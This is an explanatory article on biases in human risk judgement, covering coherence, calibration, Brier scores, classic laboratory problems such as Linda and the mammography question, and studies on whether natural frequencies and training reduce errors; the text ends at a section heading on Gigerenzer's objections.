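# Bias in Human Risk Judgement and Whether Training Corrects It

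## What counts as a biased risk judgement

Risk judgement is the estimation of how likely a harm is and how large it would be, as when a patient considers an operation or a safety engineer assesses a hazard. Since the 1960s psychologists have tested how well people judge risk, and much of their work concerns heuristics, mental shortcuts that answer a hard question by using only part of the information. Heuristics often give adequate answers, but they can also produce a bias, an error that leans in the same direction across people or occasions. Researchers generally agree that people misjudge some dangers, but they disagree about how badly and whether training can correct it, partly because they disagree about what standard to measure judgements against.

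### Estimates, severity and worry

A person may accept that a brain tumour is very unlikely, consider it one of the worst illnesses, and still be afraid of getting one. Ferrer, Klein and colleagues (2018) used a similar case to separate likelihood from fear in *When does risk perception predict protection motivation for health threats?* They asked 94 people about 32 health threats, from static shock to a serious heart attack. For each threat, people rated how likely they were to get it, how physically serious it would be, and how afraid they were of getting it. In a pilot study of 116 people, ratings of likelihood and fear had a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.5, depending on the illness, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

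Findings differ on how closely worry follows estimates of risk. Sjöberg (1998), in *Worry and Risk Perception*, found only a weak correlation between the two, even when both concerned the same hazard. In *Determinants of priority for risk reduction*, a questionnaire study of 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis and 150 non-experts, worry depended largely on people's probability judgements and explained much of their demand for action. The boundaries between the components of risk perception are also unsettled. In the British data of *Analysis of the components of cancer risk perception*, some gut feelings of vulnerability grouped with fear, and judgements of likelihood split into a numerical and a more reflective kind.

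Only some risk judgements can be mistaken. An estimate that a country has 50,000 road deaths a year can be checked against official records, but worry about road deaths cannot. Calling that worry out of proportion requires a view on how much a particular kind of death ought to trouble people, which is a question of values. Severity judgements can be checked when they concern something recorded, such as days in hospital, but not when they are ratings such as 8 out of 10 for "devastating". Even a likelihood judgement cannot be checked if it is given on a scale from 1 for "unlikely" to 7 for "likely", as in the study by Ferrer and colleagues, because no fact makes 5 the right answer.

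Surveys often don't separate probability, severity and feeling. Wilson, Zwickle and Walpole (2019), in *Developing a Broadly Applicable Measure of Risk Perception*, found that many ask about "risk" in general or about probability alone. In an experiment with 1,352 people, Meier and Song (2025), in *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement*, found that ratings of severity and feeling moved closer to the probability ratings when the probability questions came first. The probability ratings were similar in either order. A high "risk" score in a survey is therefore weak evidence that people have overestimated anything, and showing bias requires an estimate that someone can check.

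### Coherence and accuracy

A risk judgement can lack coherence or accuracy. A person's probabilities are coherent if they are consistent with one another under the rules of probability. A judgement is accurate if it agrees with what is true or what later happens. Many psychologists call accuracy "correspondence".

Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, give two of the rules that coherence requires. If exactly one of several outcomes must occur, their probabilities add up to 1. And the probability that A and B both happen is the probability of A times the probability of B given that A has happened:

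p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B|A)

Suppose a homeowner estimates a 30% chance that the house will burn down next year and a 70% chance that it will not. These estimates are coherent because they add up to 100%, but if fire destroys one such house in 3,000 each year, the 30% is far too high. A neighbour who estimates a 0.03% chance of a fire and a 95% chance of no fire has the danger about right, but the estimates are incoherent because they add up to only 95.03%.

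Wright and colleagues compare a coherent but inaccurate judge to a metre rule that is really 99 cm long, which gives the same wrong answer every time. They compare an incoherent judge to an elastic rule, which is useless because its answer keeps changing. By this reasoning, coherence is necessary for dependable accuracy but does not guarantee it. But in two earlier studies, members of the team found no relation between how coherent people were and how well their probabilities matched events. When they computed compound probabilities mechanically from people's simpler ones, the results matched events no better than direct guesses did. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, by contrast, superforecasters (people selected for unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments) tied with or beat less accurate forecasters and undergraduates on tests of coherence. Good forecasters may well be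 more coherent than other people, even though making someone's probabilities coherent does not by itself make them more accurate.

Coherent beliefs can also look plainly irrational. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe a gambler who thinks tails grows more likely with each consecutive head. His probabilities can be perfectly consistent with one another and conflict only with his belief that past tosses don't affect the next one. Tversky and Kahneman wanted judgements to fit all of a person's beliefs, but conceded that no simple formal procedure could test for this.

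Accuracy is the more natural standard, but measuring it requires a known outcome. Wright and colleagues conclude that when events lie in the far future and nobody can check the forecast, the only strategy left is to make sure the judgements are coherent.

### Bayes' rule

The demand for coherence is hardest to meet when new evidence arrives. The multiplication rule above works in either order, so p(B) × p(A|B) must equal p(A) × p(B|A). Dividing both sides by p(B) gives Bayes' rule:

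p(A|B) = p(B|A) × p(A) / p(B)

The probability of a hypothesis after seeing the evidence equals its initial probability, multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true, and divided by the overall probability of the evidence. The initial probability often comes from a base rate, which is how common something is in the relevant population.

Suppose a building has a fire on one night in 1,000, and its smoke alarm sounds on 95% of nights with a fire and 2% of nights without one. On any given night, the probability of a fire and an alarm is 0.001 × 0.95 = 0.00095, and the probability of a false alarm is 0.999 × 0.02 = 0.01998. When the alarm sounds, the probability of a fire is therefore 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.01998), or about 4.5%. Someone who answers 95% has mistaken p(alarm|fire) for p(fire|alarm) and left out the base rate.

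Leaving the building is still sensible at a 4.5% chance of fire, because the harm would be so large. The rule only makes the residents' probability estimates consistent with one another. If fires are ten times as common as the residents think, they can apply the rule correctly and still get a wrong answer.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A single outcome cannot refute a forecast of 70%, because the forecast allows a 30% chance that the event won't happen. The usual check is to measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, over a batch of forecasts. Of ten events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about seven happen. If only four happen, the forecaster looks overconfident, meaning surer than the record warrants. If all ten happen, the forecaster looks too cautious. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see five or fewer of the ten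 happen about one time in seven by luck alone, so a fair verdict needs many more forecasts.

Tversky and Kahneman remark that people don't naturally group their past predictions by the probability they assigned, so someone may never notice that only half of their 90% predictions came true.

Calibration is not the whole of accuracy. One forecaster gives 70% to each of ten events, and seven happen. Another gives 100% to exactly those seven and 0% to the other three. Both are calibrated, and the second is far more useful. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, picks up the difference. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better. For a single forecast of 0.7:

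- if the event happens, the score is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09;
- if it does not, the score is (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49.

Over the ten events, the first forecaster's average score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21, and the second's is a perfect 0. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes 70% but announces 90% to sound decisive should expect an average score of 0.25, which is worse than the 0.21 expected from announcing 70%. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. However, Tversky and Kahneman report that such rules did not eliminate overconfidence in the studies they reviewed.

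Some tournaments add the squared gap for the event happening to the squared gap for it not happening, so their scores run from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. On this scale, a forecast of 0.7 earns 0.18 if the event happens and 0.98 if it doesn't, and always forecasting 50% earns 0.5. Readers need to know which scale a tournament uses, because a score of 0.2 is quite good on the scale from 0 to 2 but barely better than guessing on the scale from 0 to 1.

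### Bias and noise

Errors in risk judgement are bias when they lean consistently in one direction, and noise when they scatter with no consistent direction. Suppose a hazard kills 100 people a year and two panels of five estimate the toll. Panel A gives 140, 145, 150, 155 and 160. Its members nearly agree, but they are biased because their average of 150 is 50 too high. Panel B gives 40, 70, 100, 130 and 160. Its estimates are noisy but show no bias as a group, since they vary widely and average exactly 100.

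The average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the estimates. For Panel A that is 2,500 + 50 = 2,550, and for Panel B it is 0 + 1,800 = 1,800. Panel B's total is only modestly better, but it needs a different remedy. Averaging its five answers removes the error completely, while averaging Panel A's leaves its bias unchanged. A lesson that people tend to overestimate this hazard would help Panel A, but it would bias Panel B if its members applied it.

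Random error can also look like bias. Suppose a forecaster's underlying opinions are sound, but the probabilities he states vary randomly around them. Some events he rates at 95% he would rate at 80% on another day, and these happen less than 95% of the time. He looks overconfident even though his underlying opinions are unbiased. Wright and colleagues cite a sizeable literature showing that random error explains much, but not all, of the miscalibration researchers have observed.

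### From cautious statisticians to heuristics

In the 1960s the leading view of human judgement was fairly favourable. The American psychologist Ward Edwards compared people's estimates with Bayes' rule in problems about drawing coloured chips from bags. People revised their opinions in the right direction but not far enough, which Edwards called conservatism. He saw people as intuitive statisticians who were too cautious with evidence.

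Kahneman and Tversky argued in 1972 that people were not Bayesians at all, not even conservative ones. An urn problem they later discussed shows why. Two-thirds of the balls in an urn are one colour and one-third another. One person draws 4 red and 1 white, and a second person draws 12 red and 8 white. The second person should be surer that the urn is mostly red. Each red ball doubles the odds and each white ball halves them, so, starting from even odds, the first sample's surplus of three reds gives odds of 8 to 1 and the second's surplus of four gives 16 to 1. Most people find the smaller sample more convincing, since 80% of it is red against 60% of the larger one. A conservative Bayesian would state odds that were too low for both samples but still rank them correctly.

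In a 1974 paper in *Science*, Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people estimate probabilities by resemblance, by how easily examples come to mind, or by adjusting from some starting number. They compared this with judging distance by sight. Sharp outlines usually mean that an object is near, so clarity is a useful cue, but relying on it on a hazy day makes people consistently overestimate distance. They thought the shortcuts "quite useful" in general, but the errors drew the attention. By April 1983, more than 420 publications had cited the paper (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983, *This Week's Citation Classic*).

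### Three positions on whether training can help

One reading of that work is that biases are hard to remove. Tversky and Kahneman noted that people with long statistical training avoid elementary mistakes such as the gambler's fallacy, but make similar mistakes when they answer more intricate problems by intuition. Experience does not help much, because people do not store it in a usable form. Readers do not discover that average word length varies more between lines than between pages, though every book contains the data. The remedy then has to come from outside the person, such as a default option that steers people towards the safer choice, or a formula or colleague that corrects the estimate afterwards. On this view, a course will teach people to solve the problems in the course but leave their other judgements much as they were. Tversky and Kahneman were less pessimistic, and closed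 by hoping that a better understanding of biases could improve judgement.

Other researchers, notably the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, hold that many apparent errors come from how the experimenter words the problem, or from judging the answer against the wrong standard. In *The Need for Rationality in a Hostile World* (Quillette, 2021), the Canadian psychologist Keith Stanovich describes two camps, the "Panglossians", who presume that reasoning is sound and doubt that laboratory results reflect real-life decisions, and the "Apologists", who grant that reasoning falls short but blame limits of memory and attention that people can't help. If the Panglossians are right, training has little to correct. The Apologists expect gains mainly from presenting information in a form that the mind handles well. A lesson might then work by teaching people to restate a badly worded risk in such a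 form, but a clearer leaflet might do the same without a lesson.

Stanovich (2018), in *How to Think Rationally about World Problems*, calls himself a "Meliorist", a word he applies to anyone who thinks human reasoning has flaws that can be corrected. He counts Kahneman and Tversky's followers as Meliorists too and praises redesigned choices, so his camp differs from the pessimists over how much of the remedy teaching can supply. He expects the answer to depend on the cause of the error. Some people lack the mental capacity to override a tempting answer, some have the capacity but don't use it, and others have never learned the relevant concept, such as a base rate. Stanovich considers it beyond dispute that the missing concepts can be taught, but says it is still an open question how far anyone can change a person's thinking habits.

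He also says in the Quillette review that he has "tacked back a bit" towards the other camps, and in an interview, Beautiful Minds' *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, he describes the vast majority of intuitive responses as rational. He says there that the standard laboratory tasks deliberately favour cases where intuition fails. Such tasks are a sound way to find out how a mechanism works, but the failure rate on them is not an estimate of how often people go wrong in ordinary life.

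A test given straight after the lesson, on similar problems, cannot distinguish between these positions, because all of them allow for some improvement there. They disagree about transfer, which is improvement on tasks or in settings other than those used in training. For example, someone might learn about base rates in a classroom and months later get an alarming medical result, with nothing to signal that the lesson applies. If biases are deeply ingrained, the lesson will probably not come to mind. If the problem is wording, much depends on how the doctor presents the figures. A Meliorist expects the lesson to help, at least for a patient who lacked only the concept.

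## Laboratory problems that expose systematic errors

The pessimistic view of human judgement rests largely on short written problems. A researcher writes a question whose answer the rules of probability fix or limit, gives it to a few dozen or a few hundred people, and counts how many break the rules. The researcher can often identify a mistake without knowing the true probability. For example, a murder to silence a witness cannot be more likely than a murder for any reason, so anyone who ranks it as more likely is wrong. Many of the famous problems concern bank tellers or letters of the alphabet, but psychologists have used the same designs to ask about illness, floods, terrorism and war.

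### Availability

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which Tversky and Kahneman called the availability heuristic. It works well enough when common things are also memorable, but people more easily remember things that are recent, vivid or easy to search for. Someone who has just watched a report on a plane crash recalls a crash at once, takes this as a sign that crashes are frequent, and overestimates the danger of flying.

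Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people estimate frequency by searching memory. They gave students at the University of British Columbia 60 seconds to list seven-letter words. Students asked for words ending in "ing" listed 6.4 on average, while those asked for words with "n" in the sixth place listed 2.9, even though every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has an "n" there. Other students estimated how many such words they would find in four pages of a novel. Their median estimate was 13.4 for the "ing" words and 4.7 for the larger class. Because different students did the recalling and the estimating, the match is only indirect evidence that people searched memory to make their estimates.

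An earlier word problem has held up less well in later research. In 1973 Tversky and Kahneman reported that most people wrongly think letters such as R appear more often at the start of English words than in third place. But they had tested only five consonants, all more common in third place. In 1998 Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer tested a wider range of letters in German and found no sign that people relied on availability. Their participants' estimates followed the real frequencies, but were too high for rare cases and too low for common ones.

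Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, looked for similar errors in decisions about danger by asking people what they would pay for $100,000 of life insurance on a flight to London. In *Rediscovering Risk*, Johnson (2004) reports that the average was $14.12 for a policy covering death from terrorism and $12.13 for one covering death from any cause. The all-cause policy cannot be worth less, because it pays out whenever the terrorism policy would, and also after a mechanical failure or a heart attack. People probably offered more for the terrorism policy because "terrorism" brings particular attacks to mind, while "any cause" brings up very little. The gap was wider for hospital insurance, where people would pay $89.10 for cover against a stay caused by disease, $69.55 for one caused by an accident, and only $41.53 for a stay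 for any reason.

Writers often quote the flight result, even though the difference was only two dollars. The purchases were hypothetical, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication. If the chance of dying on the trip were one in a million, the policy would pay out ten cents on average, yet both groups offered more than a hundred times that. People may be willing to pay a high price for peace of mind, but the word "terrorism" accounts for only a small part of what they offered.

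### The conjunction error

The insurance buyers broke a rule that follows from the multiplication rule. Since p(B|A) is never more than 1, two events together can't be more probable than either one alone. Judging them more probable is a conjunction error.

The best-known example describes a woman named Linda, who is 31, single and outspoken. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice as a student. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

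They explained this by the representativeness heuristic, which means judging probability by resemblance. "Feminist bank teller" fits the description of Linda better than "bank teller", so readers judge it more probable. Other students ranked a longer list of statements by how well Linda resembled each type of person, and their ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the probability ranking. When the researchers removed the description and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the rule.

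Statistical education did not reliably prevent the error. In a version that placed the two statements among six others, 85% of doctoral students in decision science, who had taken several advanced courses in probability, made the error, compared with 89% of undergraduates with no statistics. In a version that made the comparison plain, only 36% of social science graduate students with several statistics courses made it. Many people who know the rule evidently apply it only when they can easily see that it is relevant.

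Medical expertise did not prevent errors in judging probability. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 internists problems that asked them to rank a patient's possible symptoms by probability. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which typically causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. Across five such problems, an average of 91% ranked a typical and an unusual symptom together as more probable than the unusual one alone, although a combination cannot be more probable than either of its parts. The ranking would have been reasonable if the doctors had taken "partial paralysis" to mean paralysis and no other symptom, but 60 of the 62 who were asked said they had not read it that way.

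The example closest to political risk comes from a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, seven months after Poland's government imposed martial law. Researchers tested 115 people there, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that relations would be completely suspended that year. The average estimates (geometric means, which keep a few large answers from dominating) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. In a student version, students estimated the probability of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America at 2.2%, and the probability of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1%.

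The proposed mechanism here is causal. An invasion would be a good reason to suspend relations, so the probability of a suspension *given* an invasion is fairly high. The forecaster thinks of that probability first and doesn't reduce it enough for the small chance of an invasion.

At least one group's average estimate was wrong, because the combined event cannot be more likely than the breakdown alone. No individual forecaster contradicted themselves, since none judged both events. The mention of Poland may have reminded one group of a route to a breakdown that the other group had not considered, and each person may then have answered sensibly. The experiment cannot identify which average was wrong. If the story about Poland inflated the estimate, forecasters should distrust detailed scenarios, but if forecasters overlooked Poland when the question left it out, such scenarios are useful reminders.

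The Linda result is easy to reproduce with the original wording, but researchers have since argued about what it means. Some readers probably take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. When Tversky and Kahneman changed the statement to a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of 75 students still made the error, so misreading may explain part of the original figure. Asking for counts of people instead of probabilities reduces the error much further.

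### Base-rate neglect

For decades, researchers have used a medical problem similar to the smoke alarm problem, in which a sounding alarm meant only a 4.5% chance of fire. Of women screened at age 40, 1% have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. Among 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, while about 95 of the 990 women without cancer also test positive. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is therefore 8 out of 103, or about 7.8%.

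Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave students in Nairobi this problem or an equivalent one about a car accident. Only 11% of the answers fell within five percentage points of the right one, and most wrong answers were too high. A version that used counts and a diagram raised the 11% to 26%. The usual explanation is that a positive test is what one would expect of a cancer patient, so people report how well the result fits the disease (80%) instead of how likely the disease is given the result. They ignore the 1% because it doesn't affect the fit.

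Doctors and medical students also often ignore how rare a disease is when they interpret a positive test. In 1978 Casscells and colleagues told 60 staff and students at Harvard's teaching hospitals about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, then asked how likely a person who tests positive is to have the disease. The correct answer is about 2%. Eleven people gave it, and 27 said 95%. Manrai and colleagues put the question to 61 people at a Boston hospital in 2014, and 14 got it right, only a slight improvement, from 18% to 23%.

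The Harvard question told doctors to assume that they knew nothing about the person's symptoms, so their wrong answers can't be defended on the grounds that doctors usually test people they already suspect of being ill, for whom the base rate is higher. Still, "neglect" overstates the failing. Many wrong answers lie between the base rate and the test's accuracy, so plenty of people give the base rate some weight, but far too little.

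### Anchoring

People who have just considered a number tend to shift their estimates toward it, even when it is plainly irrelevant. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked them what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number and adjust away from it, but stop too soon. Other psychologists think that considering a number brings to mind facts that agree with it, so that someone who wonders whether the share is as high as 65% starts listing African countries.

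Enke and colleagues gave each student a low anchor (19 or 20) or a high one (80 or 81), based on the last digit of a phone number and the year of birth. The students first said whether a quantity, such as the minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, was more or less than their anchor, and then estimated it. Each extra point on the anchor raised the estimate by about half a point, so two students with the same knowledge but different phone numbers could give estimates almost 30 minutes apart.

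Anchoring has one of the best replication records in psychology. In 2014 the first Many Labs project, which repeated 13 published findings with 36 groups of participants, found larger anchoring effects than the original study had. The evidence is more mixed when people put a price on goods instead of estimating a fact. Knowledge probably matters. Few people have much idea how long light takes to reach Jupiter, so even an implausible number can shift their guess. An engineer who knows the failure rate of a valve should be harder to influence, but experiments with students and unfamiliar facts don't measure how much harder.

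### Feelings in place of probabilities

In 2000 Finucane, Slovic and colleagues proposed that people judge both the risk and the benefit of a hazard from a general good or bad feeling about it, which they called the affect heuristic. If so, information about benefits alone should change judgements of risk. To test this, they gave people short texts on nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. People who read that a technology was very useful tended to judge it safer, and people who read that it was dangerous tended to judge it less useful.

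In two larger replications, risk and benefit judgements again moved in opposite directions, although reading that a technology had low benefits did not make people think it riskier. This pattern is not always a mistake, because a reader might reasonably guess that somebody has already looked into the dangers of a technology that society relies on heavily. The experiments show that people fill in missing information in a predictable direction, but they had no correct risk figure to check the judgements against.

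Strong emotions may also lead people to focus on how bad an outcome would be and give little thought to how likely it is, as the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) argues in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*. He thinks this is why people often worry more about terrorism than about statistically larger risks.

Much of the experimental support comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee, who in 2001 asked people what they would pay to avoid either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but harmless electric shock, with some people facing a 1% chance and others a 99% chance. For the penalty, the median payment was $1 at 1% and $18 at 99%. For the shock, it was $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%, so a 99-fold increase in probability raised the payment by less than half.

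In a companion experiment, people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. Most took the cash when they were certain to get their choice, but most took the kiss when they had only a 1% chance of getting whichever they chose, as if the low odds barely reduced the kiss's appeal. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) tried to replicate this and found a tiny difference in the opposite direction (d = −0.08, or less than a tenth of a standard deviation). It is the only attempt listed on the page for the original paper, *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, in the replication atlas kept by the open-science group FORRT, which records it as failed.

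That replication tested the kiss but not the shock. The theory could fail for attractive prizes and still be right about dreaded harms, but the shock result now has little support. Huber and colleagues studied how people evaluate risky decisions in 1997 and found that only 22% of participants asked for information about probabilities. This suggests that people don't give probability much thought, but it doesn't show that emotion is the cause. The claim that fear in particular makes people less sensitive to probability is plausible but weakly supported.

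### Scope neglect

People's responses can also be insensitive to the size of a harm. In Exxon-funded research in the early 1990s, Desvousges and colleagues asked what people would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. Different groups read that the measure would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88. Kahneman explained this by saying that people picture a single exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and that their offer depends on how this image makes them feel and hardly at all on the number of birds.

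Economists who run such surveys objected to the wording because the questionnaire also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so anyone who went by the percentages saw three similarly small losses. Exxon also had a stake in the outcome, since surveys of this kind could raise the damages it owed for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. The economist Richard Carson later listed more than 30 surveys in which people offered more for a larger benefit.

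People usually don't offer much more money to prevent a much larger harm. When Carson and Robert Mitchell asked about cancer risks from chlorinated drinking water, a risk 600 times as large raised the average payment only about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. The payments were not very sensitive to the size of the risk, but a proportional payment would have been about $2,300, and few households would pay that for slightly cleaner water. Payments also don't measure how large people think a harm is. Someone who gives $80 to wildlife however many birds are at risk may have a fixed budget for good causes and an accurate idea of how many birds die.

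### Whether people do better when it matters

Tversky and Kahneman ran an early test of a common defence of human judgement, that these errors come from students who have no reason to try. They used a die with four green faces and two red ones. Students chose a sequence of colours to bet on, with a $25 prize if it came up during 20 rolls. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another added a green at the start, which made it look more like the die because it had a higher share of green. The longer sequence can't come up without the shorter one, so the shorter one is the better bet. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, compared with 62% of those who only imagined the bet.

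Enke and colleagues raised the stakes much further. Their 1,236 students first answered two questions for no bonus, then two of another type for a bonus of either 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 shillings (about $130), which was more than a typical participant's monthly income. Sessions were randomly assigned to the small or large bonus. Besides the base-rate and anchoring problems, the tasks included a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, and questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but many people say 10.

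Students who could win a month's income spent about 40% longer on each question. It did them little good:

| Task | Correct with the small bonus | Change with the large bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates, as percentages | 11% | −3 points |
| Base rates, as counts with a diagram | 25% | +7.5 points |
| Card puzzle, abstract | 19% | −5 points |
| Card puzzle, about under-age drinking | 59% | +3 points |
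| Questions with a tempting wrong answer | 38% | +10 points |

Only the gain on the tempting questions was statistically significant. The anchoring effect did not weaken at all. The sample was large enough to rule out a gain of more than 4 points on the base-rate problem with percentages, but a gain of up to 18 points remains possible on the version with counts. The 68 researchers and economics students asked for forecasts had predicted much larger gains.

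This fits Stanovich's distinction between people who fail to override a tempting answer and people who have never learned the relevant concept. Extra effort helps someone notice that 10 shillings is wrong, because the sum is easy to check, but it does not help someone who has no method for combining a base rate with a test result. If so, telling people to concentrate will do little to correct base-rate neglect, and instruction or clearer figures will work better.

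The experiment does not establish how people behave when a lot is at stake in real life. The participants worked on unfamiliar problems in a single session, while a patient considering an operation can ask another doctor, look up the base rate or wait a week. Paying participants a larger bonus does not test whether these steps help.

### From laboratory errors to everyday ones

When participants are randomly assigned to versions of a problem, a reliable difference between the groups must come from the version. Such experiments are therefore good at establishing which way a cue pushes judgement. The percentage who err is harder to interpret, because it depends on the problem the researcher chose to write. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55, and 58%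 wrongly chose the second. The error rate fell to 29% when the age belonged to a different, unrelated man. Neither figure measures how often people misjudge the likelihood of heart attacks, because nobody has counted how often they face either kind of question in daily life.

High error rates on several problems don't mean that most people make all the errors. Suppose that 80% of people fail each of four problems. If the same people fail every time, 80% make all four errors. If the failures are independent, 41% do, and if they overlap as little as possible, 20% do. Enke and colleagues gave each student only two of their four types of task, so even their large sample can't show how many people would fail all four.

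An incoherent answer may also do no harm. The United States and the Soviet Union did not suspend relations in 1983. On the Brier scale, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 1, a forecast of 0.14% scores about 0.000002 and a forecast of 0.47% about 0.00002, and no government would have acted differently on one than on the other. With the cancer test, the harm depends on what happens next. A woman who thinks she has an 80% chance of cancer and a woman who knows it is 8% should both go for a second test. The mistake causes the first woman some frightening weeks, and much greater harm if she agrees to surgery without the second test.

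Finally, laboratory problems usually state the probabilities, while in ordinary life people mostly learn them from experience. Johnson describes work by Weber, Shafir and Blais in which people who read the odds gave rare events too much weight in their choices, while people who learned the odds by drawing cards gave those events too little. A patient who reads that an operation kills one person in 10,000 may therefore be too frightened, while a driver who has gone 30 years without a crash may not be frightened enough. Teaching both of them to worry less about rare dangers would make the driver's judgement worse.

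## Experiments that make the errors shrink

Many of the laboratory errors become rarer when researchers reword the problem. Since the late 1980s, Gigerenzer and other critics of Tversky and Kahneman have redone the best-known experiments, usually replacing percentages with counts of people, and far fewer participants have made the errors. Both sides accept most of these results but disagree about what they imply, including whether people will keep making the same mistakes when the risk hasn't been reworded.

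### The cancer test in percentages and in counts

There are two ways to solve the mammography problem. One is to apply Bayes' rule to the percentages (a 1% base rate, 80% detection and 9.6% false alarms):

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103, or about 7.8%.

The other is to count, as before. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 women without cancer, 95 also test positive. So 103 women test positive, and 8 of them have cancer.

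Psychologists call counts of this kind natural frequencies. Each group is part of the one before it, so the 8 and the 95 already reflect how rare cancer is, and a reader who never thinks about the base rate still gets the right answer. Counts from separate groups don't include the base rate. If a leaflet states that the test flags 80 of every 100 women with cancer and 96 of every 1,000 women without it, the reader still has to work out how many women have cancer and how many don't.

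Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, tested 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' rule. The students worked through 15 problems twice, a week apart, once with percentages and once with counts, and wrote down their reasoning. An answer passed only if the figure was right to within rounding and the notes showed a sound method. The pass rate was 16% with percentages and 46% with counts. In a shorter version, which directly stated how many people had both the disease and a positive test, the pass rates were 28% and 50%.

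The students' notes show several different mistakes. When the problems used percentages, 67 of 433 answers repeated the detection rate (80% in the cancer problem), compared with 36 of 445 when they used counts. Another 39 of the percentage answers were the base rate multiplied by the detection rate (0.8% in the same problem). Those students used the base rate but left out the false alarms, so "base-rate neglect" is the wrong name for their error.

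Doctors also do better with counts. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report a later experiment in which doctors found the right answer 46% of the time with counts, compared with about 10% with percentages. The gain appeared in all four diagnostic problems.

Most people still get the answer wrong, even with counts. A 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs pooled 35 studies with 9,611 participants. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) gives its average success rates as 4% with percentages and 24% with counts. The Salzburg students probably did better than average because they were at university, were paid and could take as long as they wanted. They spent an average of 73 minutes on the first session.

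Weber and colleagues investigated why the other three-quarters go wrong, and found that many people who receive counts convert them to percentages and then get stuck in the harder calculation. They blame schooling, because German pupils spend years calculating with probabilities, and more advanced textbooks use counts in fewer of their solutions to statistical problems. Experimenters have long known that a familiar method can keep people from noticing a simpler one. In a 1942 study by Abraham Luchins, people who had learned a complicated way to measure out water with three jars kept using it on problems with a much easier solution.

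Counts can also make a problem harder. In one experiment from *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning*, the figures described a sample of one size and the question asked about a sample of another. People then did better when the question asked for a probability, whichever form the figures took. A probability applies to a sample of any size, while a count such as "8 of 103" has to be rescaled.

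### Teaching people to translate

A patient can't choose how a hospital words its figures, so the more useful skill is to turn percentages into counts without help. Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, gives results for three groups who learned to do this:

| Learners | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 160 gynaecologists | 21% | 87% |
| Medical students in their final year | 23% | 88% |
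| College students, after a two-hour course | 10% | 90% |

The college students were still at 90% three months later. The gynaecologists had chosen from four possible answers, so their 21% was slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

These gains are large, and much larger than the gain from giving untrained people a problem stated in counts. The lesson probably teaches people that counts are a legitimate method and gives them practice in using them, which the wording alone does not do. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the people in these trials had just spent an hour or two on the same kind of problem that was on the test.

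Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015), in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, tested whether the skill transfers to harder problems. They taught medical students to translate simple problems, with one test and two possible conditions, into natural frequencies. The students then solved 81% of problems with two tests and 40% of problems in which one test had three possible results. This shows transfer only to similar problems, since the harder ones looked much like the easier ones and came from the same teachers. Researchers in these trials did not observe how doctors explained positive results to patients in their clinics.

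### Gigerenzer's objections and the 1996 reply

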